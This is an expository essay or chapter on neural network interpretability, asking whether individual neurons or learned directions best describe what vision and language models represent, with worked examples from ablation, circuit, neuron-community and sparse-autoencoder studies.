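Paul Smolensky had analysed the role of the nonlinearity decades earlier, in a chapter of *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986). A network's state can be described by the activity of each unit or by how strongly each of several patterns is present across the units. Smolensky asked when the two descriptions are equivalent.

Suppose the units feed into one another, and the vector u of their activities changes at each step to Wu. Let p list the strengths of the patterns, so that u = Pp, where each column of P is one pattern. The patterns then follow the rule

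p → (P⁻¹WP)p

In a linear network, the rule for patterns has the same form as the rule for units, with a different weight matrix. A pattern therefore behaves exactly as if it were a unit, and we can't tell from the equations which description is the "real" one.

With a nonlinearity, the units follow u → σ(Wu), but the patterns follow p → P⁻¹σ(WPp), which generally does not have the form σ(Mp) for any matrix M. For example, suppose two ReLU units each feed only into themselves with a weight of 1, and the patterns are A = (1, 1) and B = (1, −1). If only B is present, at strength −1, the activities are (−1, 1). The ReLUs change them to (0, 1), which is ½A − ½B. A was absent before, and B has a negative strength, which no ReLU could output. Each unit's new activity depends only on its own input, but each pattern's new strength also depends on the strength of the other pattern.

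The unit and pattern descriptions are thus equivalent only in linear networks, and only while the network is intact. Deleting one unit damages every pattern that includes it, whereas deleting one pattern slightly changes many units. Researchers running an ablation experiment therefore have to choose between the two descriptions, even when they are mathematically equivalent for the intact network.

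Smolensky thought that exact laws apply only to the units, but that familiar concepts correspond to patterns over many units rather than to single ones. A neuron can be special in the network's equations without having a meaning that a person would recognise.

### Neurons against random directions

Whether neurons have recognisable meanings is an empirical question, and the first well-known answer was discouraging. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared neurons with random directions. The paper is now better known for showing that tiny changes to an image can make a network misclassify it.

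At the time, researchers usually interpreted a neuron by collecting the images that activated it most and looking for a common theme. Szegedy and colleagues did this with images the network had not trained on, then did the same for a randomly weighted sum of all the neurons in the layer. They tried both on a network that classifies handwritten digits and on AlexNet, an influential classifier of photographs.

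The images for random directions looked as coherent as those for neurons. One neuron in the digit network seemed to respond to diagonal straight strokes, and one random direction to a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that meaning lies in the whole space of activations and not in individual units. They judged the images by eye, however, and reported no count or score.

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) tested the claim quantitatively. If interpretable concepts appear in most directions, rotating a layer should replace one set of concepts with another of about the same size, whereas if training aligns concepts with neurons, rotation should reduce the number of concepts.

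Their networks were convolutional, which means that each unit applies the same weights at every position in an image and produces a map of activations. Bau and colleagues assembled images with labels for 1,197 visual concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, they highlighted the locations where its activation was in the top 0.5% across the whole dataset. They then compared the highlighted area with the area each concept covered:

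IoU = pixels in both areas / pixels in either area

A unit counted as a detector for a concept if this ratio, called intersection over union, was above 0.04. That is a lenient standard, since a unit that highlights 100 pixels and a concept that covers 160 need to share just over 10. The layer's score was the number of different concepts with at least one detector, counting only each unit's best match.

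Bau and colleagues applied this to a layer of 256 units in an AlexNet that had learned to recognise 205 types of scene. After a random rotation of the layer, 80% fewer distinct concepts had a detector. The number fell gradually as they rotated the layer further. They rotated the activations after the nonlinearity, so the next layer could undo the rotation exactly and the network classified images just as well as before. The rotated axes were therefore mathematically valid descriptions of the same layer, but none of them was a neuron's output.

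An extended version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a significant drop for two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects. For most concepts, the best single neuron was also a better match than the best axis of the rotated layer.

The two tests may disagree partly because they examined different amounts of a direction's behaviour. Szegedy and colleagues looked at a handful of top images, which can look alike even if the direction has no special meaning. Take the animal classifier's local code, in which each neuron stands for one species, and choose a direction that scores tigers 0.6, zebras and horses 0.5, and lions 0.4. The top images are all tigers, so this arbitrary direction looks like a tiger detector. But it barely separates tigers from zebras, and if activations vary a little between photographs of the same species, a larger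 sample of high-scoring images will contain both. Almost any direction in this code would pass the top-images test, even though the code is perfectly local.

Bau and colleagues' measure is harder to pass by accident because it uses every highlighted location in the dataset and penalises a unit for missing most of a concept. But a unit gets no credit for a concept missing from the labels. Human raters accepted 71% of the labels the method gave to interpretable units in the last convolutional layer, but only 37% in the first, where the dataset had few suitable labels for simple textures and colours. Some of the rotated axes may also have represented concepts the dataset didn't label. Still, the unrotated layer was scored against the same list of concepts, so missing labels would explain the 80% drop only if rotation made unlabelled concepts much more common. I find no reason in either experiment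 to expect that, and the quantitative result deserves more weight.

 It shows only that neurons beat *random* directions, however, and a direction chosen with care might beat both.

Godfrey and colleagues later tied this advantage to the activation function. They repeated the rotation test on a standard ResNet-50 image classifier and on two networks with no activation function at the output they measured. Without a ReLU, rotating the layer did not reduce the number of interpretable units. This fits the algebra, because the neurons' axes should be no more interpretable than other axes when nothing privileges them.

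### One task, three kinds of code

Van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*, went further and derived what individual neurons come to represent under different activation functions. They studied networks in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. The output is

f(x) = (1/N) Σ_i a_i φ(z_i(x))

where N is the number of neurons in the last hidden layer, φ is the activation function, z_i is neuron i's input sum, and a_i is its readout weight. The theory applies when N and the number of training examples are both very large.

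Dividing by N has a large effect on what the network must learn. Suppose 10,000 neurons have activations with no systematic relation to their readout weights. Their contributions partly cancel, and the sum is typically around 100. Dividing by √N = 100 gives an output of about 1, so a network scaled that way can fit the task with hidden neurons that stay close to random. Theorists call this the *lazy* regime. Dividing by N = 10,000 gives only 0.01. To reach an output of about 1 without very large readout weights, the activations must line up with those weights so that their contributions add. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky therefore penalised large readout weights, more strictly the more training examples there were.

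They took a Bayesian approach rather than following a single training run. In this approach, every possible setting of the weights has a probability, which is higher if the network fits the training data and if its weights are small. They calculated what typical networks look like under this distribution and checked the results by drawing samples, which amounts to training for a long time with added noise.

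They define a neuron's *code* as the set of classes that activate it. A neuron with the code 1-1-0 is active for the first two of three classes and inactive for the third. A layer's *coding scheme* is the collection of codes its neurons use. Their simplest task had three classes, with half the examples in the first and a quarter in each of the others. The inputs were at right angles to one another and had random labels, so nothing about them favoured a particular code.

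| Activation function | Coding scheme | What the last hidden layer's neurons do |
|---|---|---|
| none (linear) | analog | All respond to every class, with different strengths |
| sigmoid | redundant | Large groups share the same few codes |
| ReLU | sparse | A few respond to one class each, and the rest carry little about the task |

The linear result holds because rotating the hidden layer and its readout weights together changes neither the network's output nor the penalty on large weights. Every rotated version is therefore equally probable, so a typical network spreads its class information over the neurons in arbitrary proportions.

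In a sigmoidal network with 500 hidden neurons, most neurons were active for two of the three classes (codes 1-1-0, 1-0-1 and 0-1-1), and a small fraction were active for all three (1-1-1). These codes depended on the target outputs used in training, which were 1 for the correct class and 0.5 for the others. Those values have nothing to do with the classes' meaning. When van Meegen and Sompolinsky lowered the 0.5 to 0.1, the 1-1-1 code disappeared and codes for single classes, such as 1-0-0, appeared alongside the codes for pairs.

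The ReLU network also had 500 hidden neurons, but three of them, one for each class, produced nearly all of its output. Their activations and readout weights were both of order √N, so the product was of order N and cancelled the division by N. A sigmoidal neuron's activation never exceeds 1, so a single one would need a readout weight of order N to have the same effect. The preference for small weights makes that very improbable compared with spreading the contribution across many neurons.

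### What a similarity kernel misses

Researchers often study a layer through its *similarity kernel*, which records how alike the activations are for each pair of inputs:

K(x, x′) = (1/N) Σ_i φ(z_i(x)) φ(z_i(x′))

On a task with two classes, van Meegen and Sompolinsky found similar kernels for all three activation functions, although the neurons behaved very differently. They explain why using two extreme cases, a network in which each class activates only one neuron and a network in which each class activates half of the neurons.

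Suppose each network has 1,000 neurons with activations of 0 or 1, and each class activates one neuron in the first network and 500 in the second. Two inputs from the same class then have a similarity of 1/1,000 = 0.001 in the first network and 500/1,000 = 0.5 in the second. Inputs from different classes have a similarity of 0 in both. The kernels differ only by a factor of 500, and they become identical if the two neurons that respond to the classes in the first network output √500 (about 22.4) instead of 1. Yet silencing one of those two neurons removes all of the first network's activity for a class, while silencing an active neuron in the second removes only 0.2% of the active neurons for that class.

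The kernel can't distinguish these cases because it sums over neurons, which discards how the representation is divided among them. Rotating the activations doesn't change it either. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky point out that rotating a sparse or redundant layer would hide a code that was obvious from inspecting the neurons.

### How neurons acquire separate roles

Before training, nothing distinguishes one neuron in such a layer from another. Reordering the neurons along with their weights gives a network with the same function and the same probability, so every neuron looks the same in an average over all possible networks. In an individual network, however, the neurons can take on different roles. Physicists call this *spontaneous symmetry breaking*, meaning that each typical solution lacks the symmetry between neurons that the rules have.

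In the last hidden layer of the sigmoidal and ReLU networks, the probable solutions form groups separated by very improbable weights. The sampler would have to pass through those weights for two neurons to swap codes, so each neuron keeps its initial code throughout sampling. Linear networks have no such barriers, and their readout weights keep drifting.

A layer can also keep the same set of codes while individual neurons change theirs. In sigmoidal networks with two hidden layers, neurons in the first layer switched codes during sampling, but the collection of codes stayed the same, and reordering the neurons at the end recovered the original pattern. A label such as "active for classes 1 and 2" would still be true of some neurons in that layer, but not always the same ones. In the corresponding ReLU networks, the neurons in both layers kept their codes.

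The schemes also appeared in networks trained on real images. When ReLU networks learned to distinguish handwritten zeros, ones and twos from 100 examples, three neurons again coded for one digit each, including on new images. Sigmoidal networks trained on 100 photographs from three classes of CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, developed a redundant code for the training photographs, but it disappeared on new ones. A neuron that seems to detect a class cleanly on the training data may therefore fail to do so on new data.

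Ordinary training may not produce such tidy codes either. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky found that the added noise wasn't essential, but they think it was essential to penalize readout weights by an amount that depends on how much data there is. Engineers don't commonly use such a penalty. The theory for ReLU networks also covers only one hidden layer, with simulations for two.

These networks learned the same task, but whether a neuron could serve as a feature depended on the activation function and scaling chosen before training. With a ReLU and division by N, one neuron could represent one class, though only three neurons in 500 did. With a sigmoid, a neuron usually represented a combination of classes and had many near-duplicates. With no nonlinearity, the neurons were arbitrary mixtures. Dividing by √N instead of N would have left the neurons mostly random whatever the activation function.

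## How well do single neurons describe today's language models?

The theory of coding schemes covers small classifiers trained in an unusual way, so researchers have to examine a language model's neurons directly to learn what they do. The results in 2023 were discouraging. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A rater scored neurons on a scale up to 14, and according to Cammarata the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it.

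Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the work by having GPT-4 write the explanations. OpenAI published the results for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. Cammarata recalls that about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by the project's most lenient measure. The figure was low partly because GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) then tested whether neurons fired on all and only the texts that fitted GPT-4's explanations, and whether intervening on a neuron changed how the model handled the concept. Even the explanations with the highest confidence had high error rates and little causal effect.

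By late 2026 several groups were reporting far better results, but "neurons are interpretable" can mean different things. It may mean that neurons are *readable*, so that a short description captures what each one does, that *few neurons suffice* for a given behaviour, or that *one neuron holds* a piece of information, so that an observer can ignore the others. None of these implies the others. For example, recalling one fact could depend on a thousand readable neurons, and a behaviour could depend on only ten neurons that nobody can describe.

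### How few neurons does a behaviour need?

Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons that Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B uses to make verbs agree with their subjects. After "The parents", the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". After "The athlete that the managers like", it should give "does" a higher probability than "do", even though the nearest noun is plural. They wanted to find a *circuit*, a small part of the network that accounts for this behaviour. In a neuron circuit, the nodes are individual neurons at particular token positions, and the edges are the influences of one neuron on another.

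Let m be the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the incorrect one, averaged over the test sentences. Two numbers grade a circuit:

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_nothing) / (m_model − m_nothing)

completeness = (m_rest − m_nothing) / (m_model − m_nothing)

For m_circuit, the researchers replace the activation of every neuron outside the circuit with its average. For m_rest, they replace only the activations inside the circuit, and for m_nothing they replace all of them. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0.

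Suppose the whole model favours the correct verb by 5 points, but by only 1 point when every neuron is set to its average. A circuit that has a margin of 4.6 by itself has a faithfulness of (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. If the rest of the network has a margin of 1.2 without the circuit, completeness is (1.2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.05. Completeness matters because a network may contain backups, as neuron 4 was for neuron 2 in the animal classifier. A circuit that includes only one of two such neurons could have high faithfulness even though the other does the same job outside it.

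No one can test every possible set of neurons. Arora and colleagues instead gave each neuron an *attribution score*, an estimate of how much it contributed to m, and built circuits from the neurons with the highest scores. A common method, Integrated Gradients, compares the sentence with a counterpart such as "The parent". If the neuron's activation is v on the original and v′ on the counterpart, then

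score = (v − v′) × average slope of m between v′ and v

The slope is how fast m changes as the activation changes. Estimating the average slope took 10 backward passes through the network, and the estimates can be noisy in deep models. A newer method, RelP, takes one pass. It holds the nonlinear parts of the network fixed at their values for the given sentence, so it can use a single slope. Where the network multiplies two quantities, RelP halves the slopes to avoid counting the product twice. With factors of 2 and 3, for example, slope times value is 6 for each factor, for a total of 12, twice the actual product.

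With RelP, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. With Integrated Gradients, the circuits had to be larger in the same network. The size of a circuit is therefore an upper limit on how many neurons the behaviour needs, and a poor attribution method can make a network look less sparse than it is.

A larger error came from treating the coordinates of the MLP's *output*, after the last matrix multiplication, as neurons, which earlier comparisons had often done. Circuits built from hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from these coordinates. Arora and colleagues suspect that this is because the nonlinearity gives the hidden layer a privileged basis, which the output lacks. A hidden neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the output, and that vector usually has nonzero entries in most coordinates,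 so one active neuron can appear as thousands of active coordinates.

The agreement task is narrow, though. Its sentences follow four templates, and m measures only whether the model prefers the singular or the plural. Replacing a neuron with its average also preserves whatever it contributes equally to every sentence, so the 200 neurons supply the difference between "is" and "are", not everything the model needs to continue the sentence. The connections between neurons are also complex. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness.

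### How many neurons does ordinary text need?

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) asked how many neurons Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needs for all of its predictions. It is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which means that each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. In every layer, they kept the 320 strongest activations among the 4,096 neurons of the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%.

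Eighteen days later, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, extended the test to 23 open models. Of these, 17 are *dense*, meaning that every token passes through the whole of each MLP. The post allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep. In Gemma 3, a family of dense models from Google, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has about 36 times as many neurons, so it needs about 20 times as many for each token.

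| Dense family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Part of the increase may come from setting the limit as a percentage of the loss. Larger models start with a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise allows them less absolute error and is harder to stay within. The counts, like the size of a circuit, are also upper limits, because the test keeps the neurons with the strongest activations rather than those that matter most to the prediction. But neither caveat comes close to explaining the gap between 286,000 and 200. The two numbers come from different tasks, and choosing between "is" and "are" takes far less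 of a network than assigning good probabilities to every possible next word.

inneratom-ai also questioned the figure of 92.2%. Besides the experts that the router chooses, each layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues had left it intact. Counting its neurons, their procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. If all the neurons compete for places in one ranking, the model needs 12% to stay within the limit. That is still sparse, and sparser than the dense Gemma models.

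The more serious objection about the router is that it can make expert neurons look selective when they aren't. If a router sends only legal documents to one expert, any neuron in that expert will appear to specialize in law, even if it fires at random on those documents. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's grouping of tokens with groups found by k-means, a generic clustering algorithm. The neurons looked almost as selective as before, so much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens. This result may not carry over to the model that Tigges and colleagues used, which was not one of the two tested and whose router depends much less on which token it is given.

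We can't tell from a low average share whether the *same* small group of neurons does the same job each time. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched Llama 3.1 8B for such groups without deciding in advance what behaviours to look for. On each of about 10 million prompts, they found the five neurons in each layer with the highest attribution scores for the predicted next token. They linked neurons that appeared together in these lists more often than their individual frequencies would predict, then split the resulting graph into communities of at most 128 neurons. They also checked the scores against an earlier study of arithmetic. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in one layer included 61% to 93% of the neurons that study had linked to adding numbers, hours, months or weekdays.

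A community then had to pass three tests on new prompts. First, deleting it had to cause a large change in the model's prediction. Second, deleting all the other neurons in the same layers, apart from a few that are active on nearly everything, had to cause only a small change. Third, deleting those layers' neurons along with the community had to cause a large change, because otherwise the small change in the second test would not show that the community mattered. Shilov and colleagues measured the changes by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. They counted a change of at least 0.7 as large and one of at most 0.2 as small.

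For 10.3% of prompts, some community passed all three tests in at least one layer, compared with 3% for random groups. The figure fell to 8.7% when a single community had to pass in four layers at once, and to 3.3% when it had to pass in twelve. Communities of at most 16 neurons passed for 6.7% of prompts. A community that passes accounts for the contribution of certain layers, while the attention blocks and the rest of the network run normally.

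For about nine prompts in ten, the search found no small reusable group, though such groups may still exist. The search looked only at the last token of each prompt, and its clustering put each neuron in one group at a time even though neurons may have several functions. The groups it did find mostly handle narrow, frequent operations. A language model classified 42.3% of them as completing common phrases such as "made up", and only 3.7% as retrieving or computing something. Grammar groups made up 2.9% of the total but accounted for 15.3% of the prompts that classified groups explained. Shilov and colleagues speculate that dedicating neurons to an operation is worthwhile when it is common and needs an exact answer, though their method also finds frequent operations more easily.

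### Does one neuron mean one thing?

Finding the neurons behind an answer doesn't tell us what they do. Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and found 257 neurons with high attribution scores. They hand-picked the 23 whose automatic descriptions were particularly meaningful and sorted them into six groups, such as "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". When they turned the groups up or down, five of the six changed the model's top answer in a way that matched their labels. Suppressing "Texas", for instance, made the model name the capital of a different state. The other 234 neurons also affected the answer, but nobody gave them such clear roles.

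To estimate how many neurons are readable, one first has to decide what to count. The neurons in Llama, Qwen and Gemma are *gated*. Each computes two weighted sums of its input, a gate g and a value u, and outputs

h = SiLU(g) × u

SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. When g is well below zero, SiLU(g) is close to zero and the gate is nearly shut. When g is 3, SiLU(g) is about 2.86, so a u of 2 gives an activation h of 5.7 and a u of −2 gives −5.7. The neuron adds h times its fixed output vector to the residual stream, so strong positive and strong negative activations push the stream in opposite directions. Researchers call the two ends of the activation range the neuron's *poles*.

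A neuron's positive and negative poles can detect quite different things. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) show that a strongly positive activation picks out roughly one direction in the input, and a strongly negative activation picks out another, almost at right angles to the first. They therefore treat every neuron as two features. This changes the definition under discussion by replacing the single function h(x) with two, max(h(x), 0) and max(−h(x), 0).

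In preliminary audits of the dense model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with minor related ones. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata warns against relying on the exact numbers, since they depend on how strong an activation must be to count and on what counts as one thing. For example, one neuron activates strongly on text about Donald Trump and more weakly on his associates and MAGA hats. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's activations seemed unrelated because they came just before the word "boat" and the software looked only at the preceding text.

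The reported share of readable neurons rose from 1.7% to 90% in three years, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The newer one comes from a much larger model, and the researchers used better tools, counted the two poles separately and focused more on strong activations. Some of the improvement is in the networks and some is in the methods, but the two percentages aren't enough to determine how much each contributed.

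Cammarata's explanation for the neurons that still look mixed is that they gained new triggers during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the finished neuron would find two triggers with nothing in common. Cammarata calls this process *recursive generalization* and compares it to a branch that sprouts smaller branches. The training history can test this explanation, because "diy" has to appear after "iy" and before "do it yourself". That test matters because an inventive reader can link almost any two phrases after the fact.

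Bricken and colleagues had earlier given another reason for mixed neurons that doesn't involve superposition. Suppose a network has a single neuron that is either on or off, and the input is always one of four equally common things, A, B, C or D, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron even if A and B are unrelated, whereas under Cammarata's account they would usually be related.

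Superposition also predicts that a network short of neurons will combine *unrelated* things. The best-known example is a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019 in InceptionV1, an older image classifier. A car detector appeared to feed into a set of dog neurons, and Cammarata and Olah concluded that the network was storing the car there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now thinks that conclusion was a mistake, because no later neuron reads the combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the same structure.

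Withdrawing one example doesn't prove that superposition is absent, and the small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained certainly learned it. But Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements at the same size and on the same data. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. In versions spanning a 300-fold range of sizes, the smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, and did not combine cars with something unrelated. This is better evidence than the reinterpreted circuit because it tests what happens when neurons are scarce, but it covers only an image model and relies on Cammarata's own judgement of which neurons are easy to interpret.

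Readable MLP neurons are also compatible with superposition elsewhere in a transformer. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not among the MLP neurons. One reason is that interference would create too much noise if both the residual stream and the neurons used it.

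### Can a description predict what a neuron does?

Tigges and colleagues sort a neuron's activations by their role in the network instead of by topic. They trace which earlier neurons drive the neuron in a given context and which later neurons use its output, then group similar cases into *modes*. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode with nearly all the causal importance. One neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

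AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron studied. Using these descriptions, a judge model could tell passages where a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. When Tigges and colleagues replaced a deleted neuron's activations with these simulated ones, they recovered 73% of the repairable damage. A model given only the descriptions could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

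The 95% is the least impressive of these results. Random text seldom has anything to do with Colorado, so the description "American states" would distinguish the passages nearly as well as "Colorado". Only a comparison with passages about Utah would reveal that "American states" is too broad. Simulation is more demanding, because the judge has to predict the strength of each activation. A vague description makes it even harder to write text that sets a new activation record, but success shows only that the description covers some of what activates the neuron.

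A neuron may fire for several reasons, but it always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream, so Shone and Dunlap asked what that vector contributes. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases it promotes the word "John", which its automatic description, based on what makes it fire, doesn't mention.

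All of these results look best for strong activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons in Gemma 3 4B with the features of transcoders, which are separate networks trained to imitate an MLP using a few active features at a time. They scored each unit by how easily one could tell the texts that activate it from texts that activate other units. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features on the strongest activations, but noticeably worse on samples from the full range.

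Describing only a neuron's strongest activations misses little if the weaker ones barely affect the network's output. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd, and the small loss from zeroing 92.2% of the expert activations supports this finding. Dense models seem to need more of their activations. The largest Gemma 3 model had to keep 21.5% of its neurons on each token, over three times the 6% that lies in those two tails. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 21.5% comes from ranking neurons on a given token and the 6% from ranking each neuron's activations across tokens. Still, descriptions of only the strongest activations probably leave out much of what a dense model uses.

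Four days after Tigges and colleagues published, testingthewaters (2026) asked in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* which texts the results were based on. Interpretability is most valuable when a model does something unexpected, so testingthewaters proposed tests on unusual inputs, including nonsense, the rare "glitch" tokens that make models behave strangely, system prompts, jailbreaks, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, such as the behaviour of a randomly generated environment. The post also set a useful minimum standard, that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

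This sampling problem, familiar from the debate over grandmother cells, also occurs in language models. Shone and Dunlap write that researchers originally abandoned neurons as units of analysis partly because explanations of them were found to change with the dataset. The large search for neuron communities relied mainly on educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text, none of which resembles a jailbreak prompt. A description that is accurate on such text may fail on the inputs that worry safety researchers most.

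### Does one neuron hold the information?

One of the communities that Shilov and colleagues found consists of six neurons, each in a different layer, that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", the model gives "essential" a probability of 0.75. Without the six neurons, its top prediction is "crucial". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", deleting the six neurons produced a median KL divergence of 4.99. The median was only 0.053 when they kept those six, plus four neurons that are active on nearly everything, and deleted the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers.

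A few neurons are clearly enough here, and they are easy to describe. To test whether any one of them held the information, Shilov and colleagues took 100 prompts, deleted the other neurons in the six layers as before, and tried all 64 combinations of keeping or deleting the six neurons.

| Neurons kept from the group | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| all six | 0.06 |
| any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
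| all but those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| all but those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| none | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 produces most of the group's effect by itself, so an observer who found it first might reasonably call it the "an" neuron. Yet deleting it from the group changes almost nothing, because the other five compensate. Someone who deleted one neuron at a time would conclude that none of the six was necessary. Shilov and colleagues call this *redundant voting* with unequal votes.

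Other groups depend heavily on one member. Seven neurons help the model copy a name from earlier in the prompt, such as the "Delta" in a file called Delta.exe. Removing one particular neuron from this group raises the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Arora and colleagues found a similarly influential neuron in the "say a capital" group. By scaling its activation, they could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", on most of 50 questions. That neuron controls what kind of answer the model gives, but other neurons determine which capital it names.

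Facts are usually spread across more neurons. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong typically requires changing many neurons, although these neurons generally represent related concepts. An observer could therefore understand each neuron and still have to examine many of them to predict the model's answer.

Many specific things have no neuron of their own. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 two-word phrases and searched for the neuron and the transcoder feature that best detected each. Given one text with the phrase and one without, the chosen neuron ranked them correctly 98.8% of the time on average. But the text that activated each neuron most almost never contained the phrase, while the text that activated each transcoder feature most contained it 75.6% of the time. A neuron that fires on the second word in any context could score high on the first test and fail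 the second. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, neurons matched 20.1% of the phrases.

A readable neuron can also leave out the distinction an observer cares about. A strong negative activation of the "John" neuron is good evidence that the model is about to favour the word "John", but the observer would need to look at other neurons to tell whether the text is about the New Testament or cracking passwords.

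## Are learned directions a better definition?

A weighted sum of several neurons might make the distinction that the "John" neuron leaves out. The direction definition generalises this idea. A feature is a vector v with one entry for each neuron, and its value on an input x is the projection of the layer's activations onto v:

v · h(x) = v₁h₁(x) + v₂h₂(x) + … + vₙhₙ(x)

A single neuron is the special case in which one entry of v is 1 and the rest are 0. In the layer that mixed stripes and mane, the stripe feature is (1, −1)/√2. If we rotate that layer again and rotate v with it, the feature's value on every photograph stays the same, but every neuron's activation changes.

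In a second version of the definition, the activations are approximately a weighted sum of directions, h(x) ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, and a feature's value is its coefficient. The two versions agree if the directions are unit vectors at right angles, but not if they overlap. With tiger, bicycle and teapot stored 120 degrees apart, a photograph of a bicycle has a projection of −0.5 onto the tiger direction but a tiger coefficient of 0. A coefficient depends on which other directions are in the list.

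Neither version specifies which vectors count as features. A layer of four neurons has infinitely many directions, including useless mixtures like "cat plus car". Researchers usually choose among them based on labels, sparsity or what happens when they intervene.

### Fitting a direction to labels

A *probe* is a readout fitted to labelled examples. To fit one for stripes, a researcher runs photographs with and without stripes through the network, records the layer's activations h, and chooses weights w and a constant b so that w · h + b is positive for stripes and negative otherwise. If the probe is also accurate on new photographs, w is the stripe direction.

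The best direction for reading a feature from the activations can differ from the direction in which the feature moves them. Suppose neuron 1 outputs y + c and neuron 2 outputs c, where y is the stripe signal and c is the brightness of the photograph. Subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1 recovers y exactly, so the best probe has weights (1, −1). Neuron 2 gets as much weight as neuron 1 even though it carries no information about stripes by itself. Adding (1, −1) to the activations to make the network treat a horse as striped would also lower the brightness signal, because stripes alone move only neuron 1.

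A probe also shows only that information is present, not that the network uses it, as the part-of-speech readout in BERT illustrated. A sufficiently complex probe can memorise the labels instead of finding anything the network encodes. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers proposed several ways to trade a probe's accuracy against its complexity but never agreed on one.

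### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without labels. It is a small network with an encoder, which turns activations h into a list of coefficients f, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild h from them:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ S(f)

Each column of W_dec is one direction in the dictionary. The first term of the loss penalises reconstruction error, and S(f) penalises using many directions at once. When σ is a ReLU, S is usually the sum of the coefficients. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 directions. On average, only 35 to 44 directions in a dictionary were active on a given token.

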